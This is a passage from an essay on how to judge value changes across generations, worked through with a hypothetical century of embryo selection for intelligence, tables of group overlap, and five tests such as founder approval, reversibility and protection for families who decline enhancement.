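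Time to argue also lets people improve on their ancestors. Many British landowners of 1750 would have rejected a society in which women voted and nobody could own a slave. If they could have vetoed the total change, such a society might never have come about. Every generation tends to regard its own values as progress, but in the case of slavery there is better evidence of progress than our agreement with the winning side. Opponents of slavery gave reasons that slave owners could understand, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano described what had been done to them.

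### Five tests and four generations

Imagine a society that uses embryo selection to raise intelligence by 10 IQ points a generation for four generations, or about a century. In every generation, a tenth of families decline. If scores keep their usual spread, the unenhanced fall behind like this:

| Generation | Average IQ of enhanced people | Share of enhanced people who score below the average unenhanced person |
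|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 25% |
| 2 | 120 | 9% |
| 3 | 130 | 2% |
| 4 | 140 | 0.4% |

The steps are the same size but have different social effects. The two groups overlap a great deal in the first generation and hardly at all by the fourth. Suppose that by then most people have also left the founders' religion, and the law has become too complicated for unenhanced people to follow a trial. There are at least five ways to test whether these changes are acceptable.

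| Test | Most people leave the religion | Unenhanced people can't follow the law |
|---|---|---|
| Would the founders approve? | No | No |
| Does the fourth generation approve? | Yes | Mostly |
| Are there reasons both could follow? | Perhaps | Only in outline |
| Could people realistically reverse it? | Yes, while some believers remain | With great difficulty |
| Can those who declined keep their way of life? | Yes | Not securely |

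Asking the founders gives a veto to people who may be prejudiced and can't fully imagine what they are judging. Asking the fourth generation has the opposite problem, because the change helped form the people who approve of it. If selection had also made them easy to please, they would approve of almost anything.

Looking for shared reasons avoids giving either side the final word. If a man left the religion because historians had found its founding documents were forged, his great-grandmother could weigh that evidence too. But if only someone with an IQ of 140 could follow his reasons, she would have to trust him, as most of us trust mathematicians about long proofs. That might be sensible, but a much more intelligent person could talk her into something false. A society that allowed only changes she could understand would be safer from manipulation but would give up some good ideas.

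To judge reversibility, we can use the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The means must be realistic because unenhanced people might keep the right to propose simpler laws but never win a vote. The enhancement itself would be even harder to reverse than the changes in the table. Children inherit the variants that their grandparents selected, so ending selection wouldn't bring back the old average. Still, reversibility isn't always desirable, since some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, should be hard to undo.

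Protecting people who decline enhancement would give the founders part of what they wanted without a veto over everyone else. It would also preserve some variety, and people who knew how to live the old way if others wanted to return to it. But parents would be declining on behalf of their children. By the fourth generation, an average unenhanced child would score below 99.6% of enhanced people, and might wish her parents had chosen differently.

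Only the founders would clearly reject the loss of the religion, and they might accept it more easily if they knew that some families would keep the faith. The change in the law is much harder to defend, because its main supporters are the people it doesn't exclude. The founders could guard against it with a constitutional rule that an unenhanced adult must be able to follow her own trial. Later generations could repeal the rule, but they would then have to vote on how far the law had moved from where it started, not just on the latest step.
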